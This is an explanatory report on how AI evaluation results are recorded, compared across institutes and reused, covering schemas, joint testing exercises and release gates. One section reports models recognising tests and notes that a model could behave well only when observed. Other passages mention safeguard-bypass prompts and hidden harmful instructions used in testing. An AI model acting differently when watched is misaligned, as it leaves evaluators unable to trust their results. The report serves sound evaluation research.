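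A result can lose more context when someone copies it again. The EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* describes a tool that posts scores on the Hugging Face pages where people download models. The format for these scores requires only the benchmark dataset, the task and the score. The tool adds a link to the full record, but other contributors can leave such a link out, and a model's owner can hide results on the model's page. Before using a score from one of these pages, an institution should look for the original record.

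Every Eval Ever is stricter about corrections and doesn't let anyone edit a record after the project accepts it. To fix a mistake, a contributor adds a new record, and the two records link to each other. If a result came from faulty data, the old record stays in the collection with a retraction notice and a brief reason. If people disagree about whether a test was fair, the maintainers can label the record as disputed, but they don't decide which run was correct. Batzner and colleagues describe these rules as a proposal, since no disputes over contributed data had arisen.

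This would suit a regulator that may have to show years later exactly which evidence it used. But the rules do not provide for notifying anyone who has relied on a record, so the regulator would have to check for corrections itself.

### An invented record

The record below is invented, including the organisations, the model and the test.

| Part of the record | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Northgate Evaluations, a third party, ran the test with Inspect AI |
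| Model | Alder AI's Heron 2, through Alder's hosted service |
| Configuration | Temperature 0, maximum answer length missing |
| Results | HarmCheck, 400 prompts in English. Share of harmful requests refused, from 0 to 1, higher is better. Score 0.94 |
| Instance data | None |
| Dates | Record created 3 September 2026, test date missing |

A hospital considering a patient chatbot built on Heron 2 could learn from this record that an outside organisation did the testing and that the model refused 376 of 400 harmful requests. If the 400 prompts were a random sample from a larger set, the hospital could also estimate the uncertainty. The standard error would be √(0.94 × 0.06 / 400), or about 0.012, so the refusal rate for the whole set would probably lie between 0.92 and 0.96.

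The hospital can't learn which 24 requests the model answered. They might have been requests for mild insults or for lethal drug doses. Without a test date or an exact version, the hospital also can't tell whether Alder has changed the model since the test. Alder's hosted service may include a filter that the chatbot would lack. Northgate may also have started with 450 prompts and dropped 50 that caused errors, in which case the score covers only the remaining prompts.

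The record also does not include how often Heron 2 gives patients wrong medical advice, which may worry the hospital more than harmful requests. The record is still useful because the hospital now knows whom to ask for the logs and what questions to ask them.

### The path and signals in Evaluation Cards

Evaluation Cards combines records of evaluation runs from Every Eval Ever with descriptions of the benchmarks and basic facts about the models. Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues chose its contents based on a review of 52 papers about evaluation practice, and refined the design through interviews. A language model drafts the benchmark descriptions from papers and online repositories, and a further step checks them for factual consistency.

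Each score has a path with up to five levels:

1. The family is a group of related benchmarks.
2. The composite is a set of benchmarks that someone publishes together, such as an index. Some benchmarks don't belong to one.
3. The benchmark is a single test with its own data and scoring method.
4. The split is a part of the benchmark, such as its algebra questions.
5. The metric is the scoring rule, such as the share of correct answers.

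Ghosh and colleagues give the example of a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a family of mathematics tests. The score is the model's accuracy on the advanced mathematics questions in MATH-500, a benchmark in a collection by the company Artificial Analysis. It therefore covers much less than the claim suggests. A safety benchmark can also be split into categories, and a regulator concerned only with biological weapons would want the score for that category rather than the overall average.

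The site then computes four signals to help readers judge the evidence. The EvalEval Coalition's *How the four signals are computed* gives the current formulas.

- Reproducibility is about whether the record discloses the settings that someone would need to run the test again. The June 2026 survey required the temperature and the maximum output length, and for agents also the agent's plan and limits.
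- Completeness is the average over 28 fields that describe a benchmark and its results, or C = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₂₈) / 28. A filled field counts as 1 and an empty one as 0, while a field with several parts can count as a fraction.
- Provenance covers who reported the score, whether they are independent of the developer, and which risks the benchmark relates to. The site relies on what the source data says about independence.
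- Comparability raises a warning when the gap between the highest and lowest reported scores exceeds 5% of the metric's scale. It ignores chance, although two runs of a 50-question test could easily differ by that much through luck alone.

The signals are not grades, and a missing warning doesn't always mean there is no problem. Northgate's invented record would get a reproducibility warning because it omits the maximum answer length. It would avoid a comparability warning only because nobody else has reported a score to compare with it.

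### The June 2026 survey

Ghosh and colleagues applied these signals to the records they had collected by 4 June 2026, which covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and results from 30 organisations. The June version of the paper gives the number of results as 101,843 in its abstract and 101,955 in the body. The larger figure is probably right, since the EvalEval Coalition's *Quickstart* also gives 101,955 for that month. The difference is too small to affect the findings.

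To measure reproducibility, the survey grouped results that shared a model, a benchmark path and a metric. Of 50,461 groups, 48,698 (96.5%) lacked at least one of the required settings. Few of these lacked only one. The maximum output length was missing from 95.6% of all groups and the temperature from 93.9%, so about 93% must have lacked both. Every group from an agent benchmark lacked the plan and the limits.

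The survey had reports from both the developer and a third party for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. The developers' records gave none of the basic settings, while the third parties' records gave 16.6% of them on average. These pairs are a small and unrepresentative part of the collection, but they give a second institution little reason to expect better public records from a model's developer than from a third party.

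Median completeness across the benchmarks was 10.7%, equivalent to three of 28 fields. Every record included the score and its type, but none linked to a preregistration, a plan that evaluators publish before a test so that readers can see whether they later changed the method.

Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of the 49,865 pairs of a model and a benchmark. Most of these parties were not the model's developer, since results came only from the developer in 15.1% of cases for agent benchmarks and 0.8% for safety benchmarks. But a second institution would usually have no other result to check against, and where several organisations did report, their scores sometimes differed considerably.

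The collection has grown since June, and the EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* now counts 134,652 groups of scores, 78% of which leave at least one setup item undisclosed. The fall from 96.5% to 78% is not evidence of better reporting. The current test has eight items, and any one of several fields is enough to disclose an item. It also skips the items specific to agents or reasoning when a record doesn't show whether they apply, so a record with very little information can avoid part of the check. In IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*, Batzner predicts that reporting practices will shift once the community sets a new standard, but these two figures can't show whether that shift has begun.

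### What the survey cannot show

The survey covered only public records. Notified bodies, government institutes and other assessors may also receive confidential files, which might include details a developer never publishes, such as its temperature setting. The survey can't show how complete those files are, so its findings apply most directly to institutions with no special access, such as a hospital or a small purchasing department.

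Even for public evidence, an empty field in the collection doesn't prove that the evaluator kept the detail secret. The detail may be in a paper's appendix or a log that no converter has read. The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer for AI evaluations* treats an empty field as "a claim not made", and the Coalition's staff do not estimate missing values. That rule is sensible for a database, but the Quickstart guide calls every undisclosed detail a claim "deliberately" not made, and the data can't show that an omission was deliberate.

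Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description in the collection. In GPT-5's results, benchmarks with a description averaged 93% completeness and the others 11%, so the median completeness of 10.7% is almost certainly the score of a benchmark without a description. That benchmark's creators may have documented it well in a paper that the software had not yet processed. The median is good evidence that a reader of this collection will often lack context, but weaker evidence that benchmark creators document their tests badly.

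Coverage is also uneven. The collection includes only language models, and it favours tests in English and the most advanced models. The EvalEval Coalition also points out that it cannot include evaluations nobody disclosed. Every Eval Ever works best for text-based tests of a single model and only partly supports human preference judgements. Human uplift studies would probably fit poorly too. Some of the most important safety evidence may therefore be the hardest to record in this form.

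### A short record for public services

Both EvalEval projects start from a test and describe it for any reader. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, starts from a public body that wants to rely on a system's output. The paper appeared in November and proposes a short assurance record with these contents:

- the intended use, and why errors or changing answers would matter there
- the model version and configuration tested
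- the evaluation population (the cases used in the test) and any exclusions
- overall results, with changes in individual answers and in the conclusions that people would draw from them
- the rule for sending outputs to a human reviewer, the person responsible for the assessment, and what would trigger further action
- any properties that nobody tested

The proposal grew out of an experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Yorke had the model sort 1,200 questions to the UK prime minister into 21 policy topics, using eight configurations that a public body might reasonably choose. Accuracy against existing human labels stayed between 68.2% and 70.3%, but 24.3% of the questions received different labels under different configurations. A record with only the overall accuracy would not show those changes.

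Excluding questions had a large effect on the score. When Yorke kept only the questions on which all eight configurations agreed, 908 of 1,199 remained, and the default configuration's accuracy rose from 69.6% to 79.0% even though its answers were the same. A department that saw the higher figure without being told about the exclusions would expect too much of the system, because its staff would still have to deal with the difficult questions that had been left out.

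Yorke also simulated a review rule that sends an output to a person when the model's probability for a topic, taken from a chosen point in the output, is below 0.99. The rule flagged 0.9% of outputs under one configuration and 41.0% under another, so a promise that "a human checks uncertain cases" could mean that staff review almost none of the output or almost half of it. Part of the gap may come from the method, since the software may read the probability before the model has reached its final answer, but that is also a reason to record how the rule works.

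Yorke's experiment covers one task and one model, so the size of these effects may differ for other tasks and models. What happened to its data also gives a practical reason to preserve instance data. The original experiment had 17 configurations, but Yorke lost the raw outputs when someone deleted the cloud environment that stored them, and labels and probabilities survived for only eight configurations.

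### What general schemas leave out

Yorke's record overlaps with the EvalEval formats on the facts of the test but goes further on its use.

| Item in Yorke's record | Every Eval Ever | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | No separate field | The benchmark's intended uses, not the buyer's |
| Version and configuration | Fields for both, but the settings are optional | A warning if required settings are missing |
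| Population | The dataset, and sometimes each case | The benchmark, the split and sometimes the number of cases |
| Exclusions | No separate field | No separate field |
| Review rule | No separate field | No separate field |
| Responsible assessor | The organisation behind the result | The reporting organisation and its relationship to the developer |
| Untested properties | No separate field | Empty fields are visible, but they may only mean missing paperwork |

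A contributor can put extra information into Every Eval Ever's free-form fields, but the validator does not require it. The omissions arise because the project included a field only if at least one existing testing tool or published result already reported that detail and contributors expected that others could report it too. A review rule does not meet these conditions because it belongs to the organisation using the system, and the evaluator may never learn what it is. The institution relying on the record will usually have to add the rule.

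Evaluation Cards leaves out most decisions that evaluators make before or during a test, such as pilot runs and changes of plan, because published reports rarely include them. So a second institution can't tell from the card whether an evaluator tried five scoring methods and published only the one that gave the most favorable result.

Official guidance also has gaps. Yorke examined 37 UK and EU policy documents and found that they generally call for testing and human oversight. However, the passages Yorke compared with the experiment do not specifically address how dropping disputed cases can raise a score. The UK's template for public transparency records lets the model specification be left blank for some off-the-shelf models.

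### The minimum contents of a reusable record

Canada's innovation department offers a shorter list. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* asks evaluators to state the purpose and context of the test, the method, the configuration, and the uncertainty and limitations, while holding back details that could enable misuse. Together with Yorke's proposal and the rules for laboratory reports, this suggests a minimum for a record that a second institution could use:

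- who ran the test, who paid for it and how they are related to the developer
- the question the test was meant to answer
- the exact system version, the date of the test, the type of access and the safeguards that were switched on
- the benchmark version, the settings and the marking method
- the declared scope, which states whether the run finished, what population it covered and what the evaluators left out
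- the result with its uncertainty, and how a qualified reader can get the individual answers
- any conditions the result depends on, such as human review, and who has to maintain them
- what the producer did not test, and what it withheld
- where to find later corrections

Neither Yorke nor the EvalEval researchers have tested whether institutions make better decisions with such a record. A long list of requirements could also discourage evaluators from publishing anything, so a public collection has good reason to keep accepting partial records. A regulator or buyer can ask for more information before relying on one.

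Most of the items would take a producer little effort to report. Evaluators already know when they ran a test and how many cases they dropped. Individual answers are harder to share because they may contain personal data or dangerous information.

### From a valid file to a valid conclusion

Northgate's invented record contains the kinds of information that Every Eval Ever requires, so a properly formatted version could pass validation. But suppose the hospital concluded from it that the chatbot was safe enough for patients. That conclusion would depend on several further claims:

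1. Northgate entered the facts correctly.
2. Its marking method correctly distinguished refusals from harmful answers.
3. The 400 prompts resemble the harmful requests that patients would make, in the languages they speak.
4. The chatbot will use the same version of Heron 2, with safeguards at least as strong.
5. Refusing 94% of such requests is good enough, and no other kind of failure matters more.

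The validator checks none of these. If Northgate had typed 0.94 instead of 0.49, the file would still be valid, because both numbers are on the permitted scale. A more complete record would make some of the claims easier to check. If it included the individual answers, for instance, the hospital could mark a sample itself.

Ghosh and colleagues warn that developers may present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation, when the score measures only the documentation. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* similarly warns that the site does not certify any model as safe or replace an audit. A thoroughly documented test can still be poor, or it can be a good test of something the hospital doesn't need to know. The hospital has to find out what its patients are likely to ask and decide how many harmful answers it can accept.

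## What happens when different institutions test the same model

Northgate's hypothetical result for Heron 2 would be more convincing if a second organisation had tested the model and got a similar score. In practice, organisations that test the same model often get different scores, and a reader has to work out whether the difference matters.

### One model, two scores

Batzner and colleagues report that LLaMA 65B scored either 63.7 or 48.8 on MMLU, depending on the testing software. A program can mark a multiple-choice question by reading the letter the model writes, or by calculating which of the four full answers the model gives the highest probability, so the same model may get a question right under one method and wrong under the other. A buyer who compared LLaMA's 63.7 with a rival's 55 from the software that gave LLaMA 48.8 would prefer LLaMA, even though the rival scored six points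 higher on that software.

Such gaps are common where results can be compared. In their June 2026 survey, Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups of results in which several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model. In 94 of them (51.9%), the scores differed by more than 5% of the metric's scale. These groups are a tiny and unrepresentative part of the collection, so the figure doesn't mean that half of all AI results are unreliable. Among all pairs of a model and a benchmark with more than one reporter, the share with such a gap was 7.2%, probably because many of those pairs have no shared metric to compare.

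### Settings, chance and different questions

Two scores can disagree for three reasons, and each needs a different response:

- Different settings. The evaluators wanted to measure the same thing but used different software, prompts, length limits or hosting. They can usually find the cause by comparing logs, and then agree on common settings.
- Random variation. A model may answer the same question differently each time, and a limited set of questions may happen to suit it. More attempts reduce the first effect and more questions reduce the second.
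- Different questions. The evaluators measured different things under the same name. Further runs make each score more precise but do not bring the scores together.

Batzner and colleagues found all three when they reran three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks and compared the marks with the official ones question by question. On a reasoning test, the official files contained empty answers from a model called Pythia, which therefore scored zero. In the rerun, Pythia did answer, and its scores were low but above zero. On a test of factual knowledge, about 92% of the marks agreed, which is consistent with ordinary randomness in the model's choice of words. On a third test, the two runs had no questions in common. Both had followed the same procedure, but a change in the order of the data had led the software to pick different examples.

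Some smaller differences remained unexplained. Batzner and colleagues note that individual answers can reveal a mismatch, but not always its cause if nobody recorded how the model was running.

Two institutions that report perplexity may be measuring different things, because some software calculates it per token and some per word. The per-word score is 3.33 higher for Llama 2 7B but only 1.43 higher for OPT-6.7B, another Meta model (12.29 against 10.86), so no fixed correction converts one score into the other. Because the total error is the same either way, perplexity per word equals perplexity per token raised to the power of (tokens ÷ words). The published figures imply about 1.28 tokens per word for Llama 2 7B and 1.05 for OPT-6.7B. If a record gives both the token and word counts, the score can be converted exactly.

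### The first joint exercise

Government institutes have tested the same models together three times, mainly to learn why their results differ. In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer. The institutes' experts met weekly and wrote down their settings, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as NAAIMES was then called.

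On GSM8K, all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The US and Singapore used the same eight examples. Their results still differed by more than five percentage points. The institutes shared their code and logs and found that their programs extracted the final answer in different ways and set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. A model can solve a problem and still lose the mark if its answer comes after the cut-off. After the institutes corrected these differences, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the US score of 96.4% and the UK's 94.8%.

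The SQuAD2.0 results did not converge in this way. The institutes reported F1 scores, which combine how much of the model's answer was correct with how much of the correct answer it gave.

| Institute | Worked examples | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | None | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |

The US team had spent extra time improving its prompts, so its score was closer to the best the model could do, while the UK's was closer to what a user might get from a simple request. No institute had made a mistake, but a regulator worried about determined misuse would learn more from the US figure. The network found that the spread of scores across prompting methods described the model better than any single score.

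The US institute also tested the model in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples contained English reasoning for every language, and the network thought that examples in each language might help the model reason more consistently.

### When a difference is larger than chance

Readers can use the GSM8K scores to separate chance from other causes. The standard test has 1,319 questions. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). This gives 0.61 percentage points for the UK's 94.8% and 0.51 for the US's 96.4%. The network published "±" figures of 0.6 and 0.5 with these scores and does not explain them, but they match these standard errors when rounded.

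The standard error of the difference between two independent tests is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which here is √(0.61² + 0.51²), or about 0.80. By convention, a difference counts as more than chance if it exceeds 1.96 times its standard error, because chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in twenty.

| Scores compared | Difference | 1.96 × standard error | Larger than chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
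| Singapore before correction (89.9) and US (96.4) | 6.5 | 1.91 | Clearly |
| UK (94.8) and US (96.4) | 1.6 | 1.56 | Borderline |
| Singapore after correction (96.2) and US (96.4) | 0.2 | 1.44 | No |

The first gap was far too large for chance, and the institutes did find a cause. The last is well within sampling error.

The UK–US gap is harder to judge, partly because the formula assumes independent tests and both institutes asked the same questions. With the logs, they could count the questions that the model got wrong in only one of the two tests. The scores correspond to roughly 69 wrong answers in the UK test and 48 in the US one. If the model got the same 30 questions wrong in both, 39 errors would be unique to the UK test and 18 to the US test. The test statistic would then be (39 − 18)/√(39 + 18), or 2.8, well above the threshold of 1.96. If the two tests had no errors in common,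 it would be (69 − 48)/√(69 + 48), or 1.9, just below the threshold. A second institution with the individual answers can therefore reach a firmer conclusion than one with only the scores.

The standard error accounts only for chance variation in which questions were chosen and how the model answered them. A result can have a tiny standard error and still be wrong because the testing software cut off the model's reasoning.

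NIST has proposed a more detailed statistical method in another publication, AI 800-3. The method separates the sources of variation and estimates both how hard each question is and how a model would do on a wider pool of similar questions. NIST tested it on 22 models and three benchmarks and found that it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

### Human and automated markers in ten languages

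In the second exercise, which ended in early 2025, Singapore ran the main tests on two models with downloadable weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. Singapore chose the settings and gave the other institutes a common marking guide. Japan and Australia ran independent tests in Japanese and Mandarin, with the same settings but slightly different computing environments.

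A language model marked every answer, and people at the institutes then did the same. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the human and automated marks differed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. Often the tested model gave a warning followed by harmful details, and the automated marker accepted the answer because of the warning.

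The Japanese team published counts for one set of 400 prompts. People found 81 of the first model's answers unacceptable, and the automated marker had passed 40 of those. They found 30 of the second model's answers unacceptable, and the marker had passed 19. The marker never rejected an answer that people accepted. An institution that received only the automated result would have put the first model's rate of unacceptable answers at 10% instead of 20%, and it would have found no errors if it had rechecked only the answers the marker rejected.

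These human marks are also imperfect, because the annotators could see which model had written an answer and how the automated marker had judged it. In Korea, four reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw the same answer again.

Local law can also change what a prompt tests. Canada's institute, which marked the Cantonese answers, pointed out that T. S. Eliot's works are out of copyright in Canada. A prompt about copying *The Waste Land* therefore did not test whether a model would help infringe copyright there. A Canadian regulator would have to drop such questions before using the score.

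### Testing agents together

The third exercise, published in July 2025, covered AI agents and had two parts. In the first, Singapore gave two models tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information, in nine languages, and the other institutes marked the results in their own languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model behaved safely in 46% of cases on average and the other in 23%. The marks from two automated markers differed from those given by people in about 23% and 28% of cases, more than in the earlier exercise with ordinary conversations. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so the comparison is rough.

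Each result came from a single run of 156 tasks per language. At a pass rate of 46%, the standard error is about four points, so two independent tests of this size could differ by 11 points by chance. The fixed 5% threshold behind the survey figure of 51.9% would often flag chance differences on a test this small, and it would miss the UK–US gap on GSM8K.

Annotators also disagreed about what counted as safe. Institutions with different privacy rules could give opposite marks to an agent that sends a patient's data to a doctor without removing the name.

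A safe result can also come from a lack of skill. When an attacker hid harmful instructions in a harmless task, both models gave safer results in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team suspected that the models were just worse at following the hidden Farsi instructions, and expected them to become less safe as their Farsi improved.

In the second part of the exercise, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran cybersecurity tests on two other models, Model E and Model F. They first agreed on a baseline with a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens and the same software tools. Each institute then changed one setting at a time. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect on the results. Small changes to the prompt or the tools made no significant difference, and neither did doubling the token limit.

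Results varied widely by chance even with identical settings. On a benchmark of 79 hacking tasks, Model F solved 45 tasks in some of its ten attempts but not in others, and Model E had similarly mixed results on 39. A single attempt could therefore have either succeeded or failed on about half of the tasks. Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts, and further attempts made little difference.

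Faulty tasks also lowered some scores. One prompt gave the agent the wrong filename, "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Any institute that used the same prompt would have tended to get the same low score, and the agreement would have looked like confirmation that the score was accurate.

The official account of the exercise also contains an error. In the detailed analysis by Seah and colleagues, Model E did worse as the temperature rose and Model F hardly changed, but their list of key findings swaps the two models. UK AISI's online summary, *International joint testing exercise*, repeats the mistake. The data support the detailed analysis, because Model E's average score on the 79 tasks fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures. An institution that relied on the summary would have adjusted the wrong model.

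### What official guidance asks evaluators to fix and report

The institutes drew on these exercises for the NAAIMES guide for outside evaluators, which they completed in July 2026. Under the guide, evaluators should keep the scoring criteria and markers the same in every comparison. Whether they should also keep the prompts and settings the same depends on the purpose of the test.

NAAIMES also asks evaluators to record and, where relevant, justify:

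- the model version, the company that hosted it and the version of the test code
- the temperature and other settings for choosing words, since answers can vary even at temperature zero
- the reasoning effort, meaning how much reasoning the model does before it answers
- whether safeguards were on, and any attempts to get round them
- the number of attempts and the rule for combining them
- every round of changes to the prompts, including versions they discarded
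- the uncertainty of the result, and any sign that the model recognised the test

The rule for combining attempts can change a score a great deal. If an agent solves a task in three attempts out of ten, the task counts as 0.3 in an average success rate but as a full success under a rule that needs only one. The average suits a buyer who wants a dependable assistant, while the one-success rule suits a regulator worried about an attacker who can keep trying.

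NAAIMES calls tuning prompts on the questions used for the final score one of the most common and consequential mistakes evaluators make. As a starting point, it suggests trying a handful of questions by hand, tuning on 70–80% of the set and keeping 20–30% for the final test. A second institution should therefore ask whether a high score came from questions that weren't used to tune the prompts.

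The network built its guide on NIST AI 800-2, a draft by the US institute that was open for comment until 31 March 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* lists the aims as validity, transparency and reproducibility, and describes adoption as voluntary. Under the draft, evaluators should define their objectives and then choose benchmarks that meet them. The network also drew on the draft for three principles of test design: results should be comparable, conditions should resemble real use as far as practical, and costs should be controlled. Researchers at Princeton University objected that accuracy is not enough and urged NIST to make reliability a separate objective.

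Both documents concentrate on automated tests of what a model can do, so neither settles what a safety regulator most needs to know. The network's guide leaves out tests of safeguards, studies of how much a model helps people with dangerous tasks, and tests of how a model tends to behave. The members also have not agreed on a common report form. *UK AISI's International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that participants at a 2025 meeting differed on how flexible a template should be.

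### From a model to a whole system

Even if every institute got the same score, that score might not predict how the model behaves in use. Most benchmarks test a model on its own, but people use it as part of a system that adds instructions, filters, software tools and access to data. The network's members agree that evaluators should test systems as well, but they have not yet agreed on how to do it.

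The effect of the software around a model varies from model to model, so a reader can't simply subtract it from a score. Batzner and colleagues compared two programs for running agents on CORE-Bench Hard, in which an agent must reproduce published research. Switching programs substantially raised the accuracy of one version of Anthropic's Claude Opus and lowered that of another. A company that builds on a tested model therefore can't assume that its own product will score the same, or that the better model in the test will still score higher.

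In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Anka Reuel, a researcher behind Evaluation Cards, says that each step from a model to a system, and then to several systems working together, adds sources of variation. Alex Mallen of the research organisation Redwood Research says in the same report that it is very difficult to learn much from results beyond the settings of the test. He still considers some findings meaningful, such as evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of goals beyond the task.

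UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises advice that Singapore's institute has published on testing whole systems. The institute recommends that evaluators identify the risks of the particular use, build a realistic test environment, and examine both the result and how the system reached it. A record made this way is more useful to an institution with the same system and users, but probably less useful to others.

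### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests that it is being tested. In the third joint exercise, one task required an agent to invent a person and apply for a US social security number in that name. The agent complied, but described the task as an exercise and advised using such simulations responsibly. In English alone, Seah and colleagues counted at least two such cases for one model and five for the other. They attribute many of these cases to unrealistic tools.

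An agent that takes a task for a simulation may do something harmful that it would refuse to do in reality, which makes it look more dangerous than it is. An agent that has learned to behave well under observation will look safer than it is. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement quoted by NPR that evaluators are losing the ability to test models in situations where the models believe nobody is watching.

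If five institutes use the same prompts, and a model can recognise them as a test, all five may get the same misleading score. NAAIMES asks evaluators to report it when a model mentions that it is being tested, but warns that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. A relying institution gains more from a test with a different design, or from evidence of how the system behaves in use, than from a repeat of the first test.

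### A small confirmatory test

A relying institution need not choose between accepting a record and repeating all the work. France's institute advises evaluators with few resources to start by asking which result would change their next step, UK AISI reports, and to begin with light testing before deciding whether to go deeper. For the hospital that wants a chatbot built on Heron 2, this might mean:

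1. Run a small random sample of questions with the recorded settings, to see whether the model still behaves as the record describes.
2. Run the same questions through the finished chatbot, with its own instructions and filters.
3. Add some questions that its patients would ask, in their languages.
4. Have staff read a sample of the answers, including those that an automated marker accepted.

The sample size limits how small a change the hospital can detect. Northgate reported that Heron 2 refused 94% of 400 harmful requests. Suppose the hospital tries 100 new prompts of the same kind and gets 80 refusals. The difference is 14 points, with a standard error of about 4.2 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the hospital should ask Northgate and Alder what has changed. If it got 90 refusals, the difference would be 4 points, with a standard error of about 3.2 points, which is compatible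 with no change.

A test of 100 prompts can expose a serious mismatch, such as a different model version or a missing filter, but it can't confirm the original figure to within a few points. If the chatbot gave a dangerous answer to one request in a thousand, the test would also miss it about 90% of the time.

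## When an old result can stand in for a new test

Even a small confirmatory test takes staff, money and access to the system, so an institution will want to know when it can skip one. The main danger in reusing an old result is stale evidence, a record that no longer describes the current system because something that affects the result has changed. In *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines*, published in October 2026, Atanu Mukhopadhyay and Shravya Reddy Nalla set out exact conditions for reusing a record and measured how often real projects break the most important one.

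Suppose a single organisation keeps changing an AI system. Its pipeline is a chain of automated steps that prepare data, train a model and test it. Rerunning every test after every change would waste money, since correcting a spelling mistake in the documentation can't alter a fairness score. The organisation therefore keeps old results and uses two programs to manage them. A planner selects which tests to run again, and a gate determines whether the new version, called the candidate, can be released. The gate applies the organisation's policy, which lists the mandatory tests for each level of risk, and does not use the planner's choices.

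### Six conditions for a valid record

The gate compares files by their digests. A digest is a short code that a program computes from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. Each test also has a contract in the policy, which lists the inputs the test depends on, how long a result lasts and who may sign it. A record q of test k is valid for candidate a at time t if it meets all six conditions:

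| Condition | What it requires | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised signer | The signature belongs to someone the policy allows to sign for this test | key(q) ∈ S(k) |
| Matching test contract | The tester worked under the test's current contract | contract(q) = C(k) |
| Matching context | The intended use, setting and risk level are the same as the candidate's | context(q) = χ(a) |
| Matching inputs | The record lists exactly the declared inputs, and each is identical to the candidate's | D(q) = D(k), and q(d) = v(d) for every input d in D(k) |
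| Not expired | The test is recent enough | t ≤ t_exec + τ(k) |
| Passed | The system passed the test | status(q) = pass |

In the fifth row, t_exec is the time of the test and τ(k) is the maximum age of a result. The gate releases a candidate only if every mandatory test has a valid record and the organisation built the candidate under the current policy.

By default, digests must be identical, but an organisation can write a looser rule for a particular test, for example to allow changes in a file's layout. The organisation must include that rule in the policy, where others can review it.

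### When reuse gives the same decision

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla prove that reusing valid records leads to the same release decision as rerunning everything, provided that four things are true:

1. The declared inputs of every mandatory test include everything that can change its outcome. If D*(k) is the full set of inputs that matter and D(k) is the declared list, then D*(k) ⊆ D(k).
2. The organisation compares every declared input by its digest or by an explicit rule.
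3. The same inputs always give the same decision, or both approaches use the same statistical rule.
4. The gate enforces the validity conditions and the list of mandatory tests.

Both approaches run any mandatory test that has no valid record. When a test has a valid record, its declared inputs are identical to those of the earlier run. These inputs include everything that can affect the outcome, so a new run would produce the same decision. The gate therefore applies the same rule to the same decisions under either approach.

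The argument fails if the declared list is incomplete. Suppose a fairness test compares results between groups of people, and someone changes the file that defines the groups. If that file isn't on the test's list, every digest the gate compares still matches, so the gate accepts the old pass even if a new run would fail.

The proof is also weaker for tests that involve chance, because two runs under the same statistical rule can give different verdicts. Suppose a chatbot would answer 92% of all possible questions correctly, and it needs 90% to pass a test of 400 randomly chosen questions. The standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so a new random test would fail the chatbot roughly one time in fifteen, even though nothing had changed. An organisation that reused a lucky pass could keep relying on it until the record expired.

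### What the gate can stop

Mukhopadhyay and Nalla built the gate and tested it against nine faults and manipulations. They compared it with two weaker designs that resemble common practice. One releases a candidate if it passes every test the planner scheduled. The other checks that every mandatory test has a signed, passing record and that the candidate names the current policy, but it doesn't check who signed each record or which version it covers.

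| Fault or manipulation | Trusts the planner | Checks signatures only | Full gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner skips a test that needed a rerun | Released | Released | Blocked |
| Team presents a record from another deployment | Released | Released | Blocked |
| Someone edits a failing record to a pass | Released | Blocked | Blocked |
| Model team signs its own result | Released | Released | Blocked |
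| Record is too old | Blocked | Released | Blocked |
| Policy changes before release | Released | Blocked | Blocked |
| Team declares too low a risk level | Released | Released | Blocked |
| Nobody ran a mandatory test | Released | Blocked | Blocked |
| An undeclared input changes | Released | Released | Released |

The full gate stopped eight of the nine attacks, while checking signatures alone stopped three and trusting the planner stopped one. All three designs also correctly handled two legitimate releases and one honest test failure. The researchers chose the scenarios and built the gate to check for most of them, so the result shows that the gate's logic works but doesn't estimate how many real attacks it would stop. Speed is not an obstacle, since the gate usually took less than half a millisecond to check nine records.

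### A replay of 714 public pipelines

To find out how often undeclared inputs cause trouble, Mukhopadhyay and Nalla examined public projects that use Data Version Control (DVC), a tool for managing AI pipelines. A DVC project has a file that lists the command, inputs and outputs of each stage. When someone runs the pipeline, DVC skips any stage whose listed inputs and settings are unchanged, with a message such as "Stage 'evaluate' didn't change, skipping" (from an example in DVC's *Running pipelines*). DVC doesn't check inputs missing from the list, so it may skip a stage even though one of them has changed.

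The researchers started with 3,524 candidate projects and kept 714 with enough history to study. They went through 38,083 commits (saved changes) and treated each stage as a test whose output is its evidence. For every commit, they applied DVC's rule to determine which stages DVC would rerun. They also analysed the code to find which files each stage used, and looked for stages that DVC would have skipped even though one of these files had changed.

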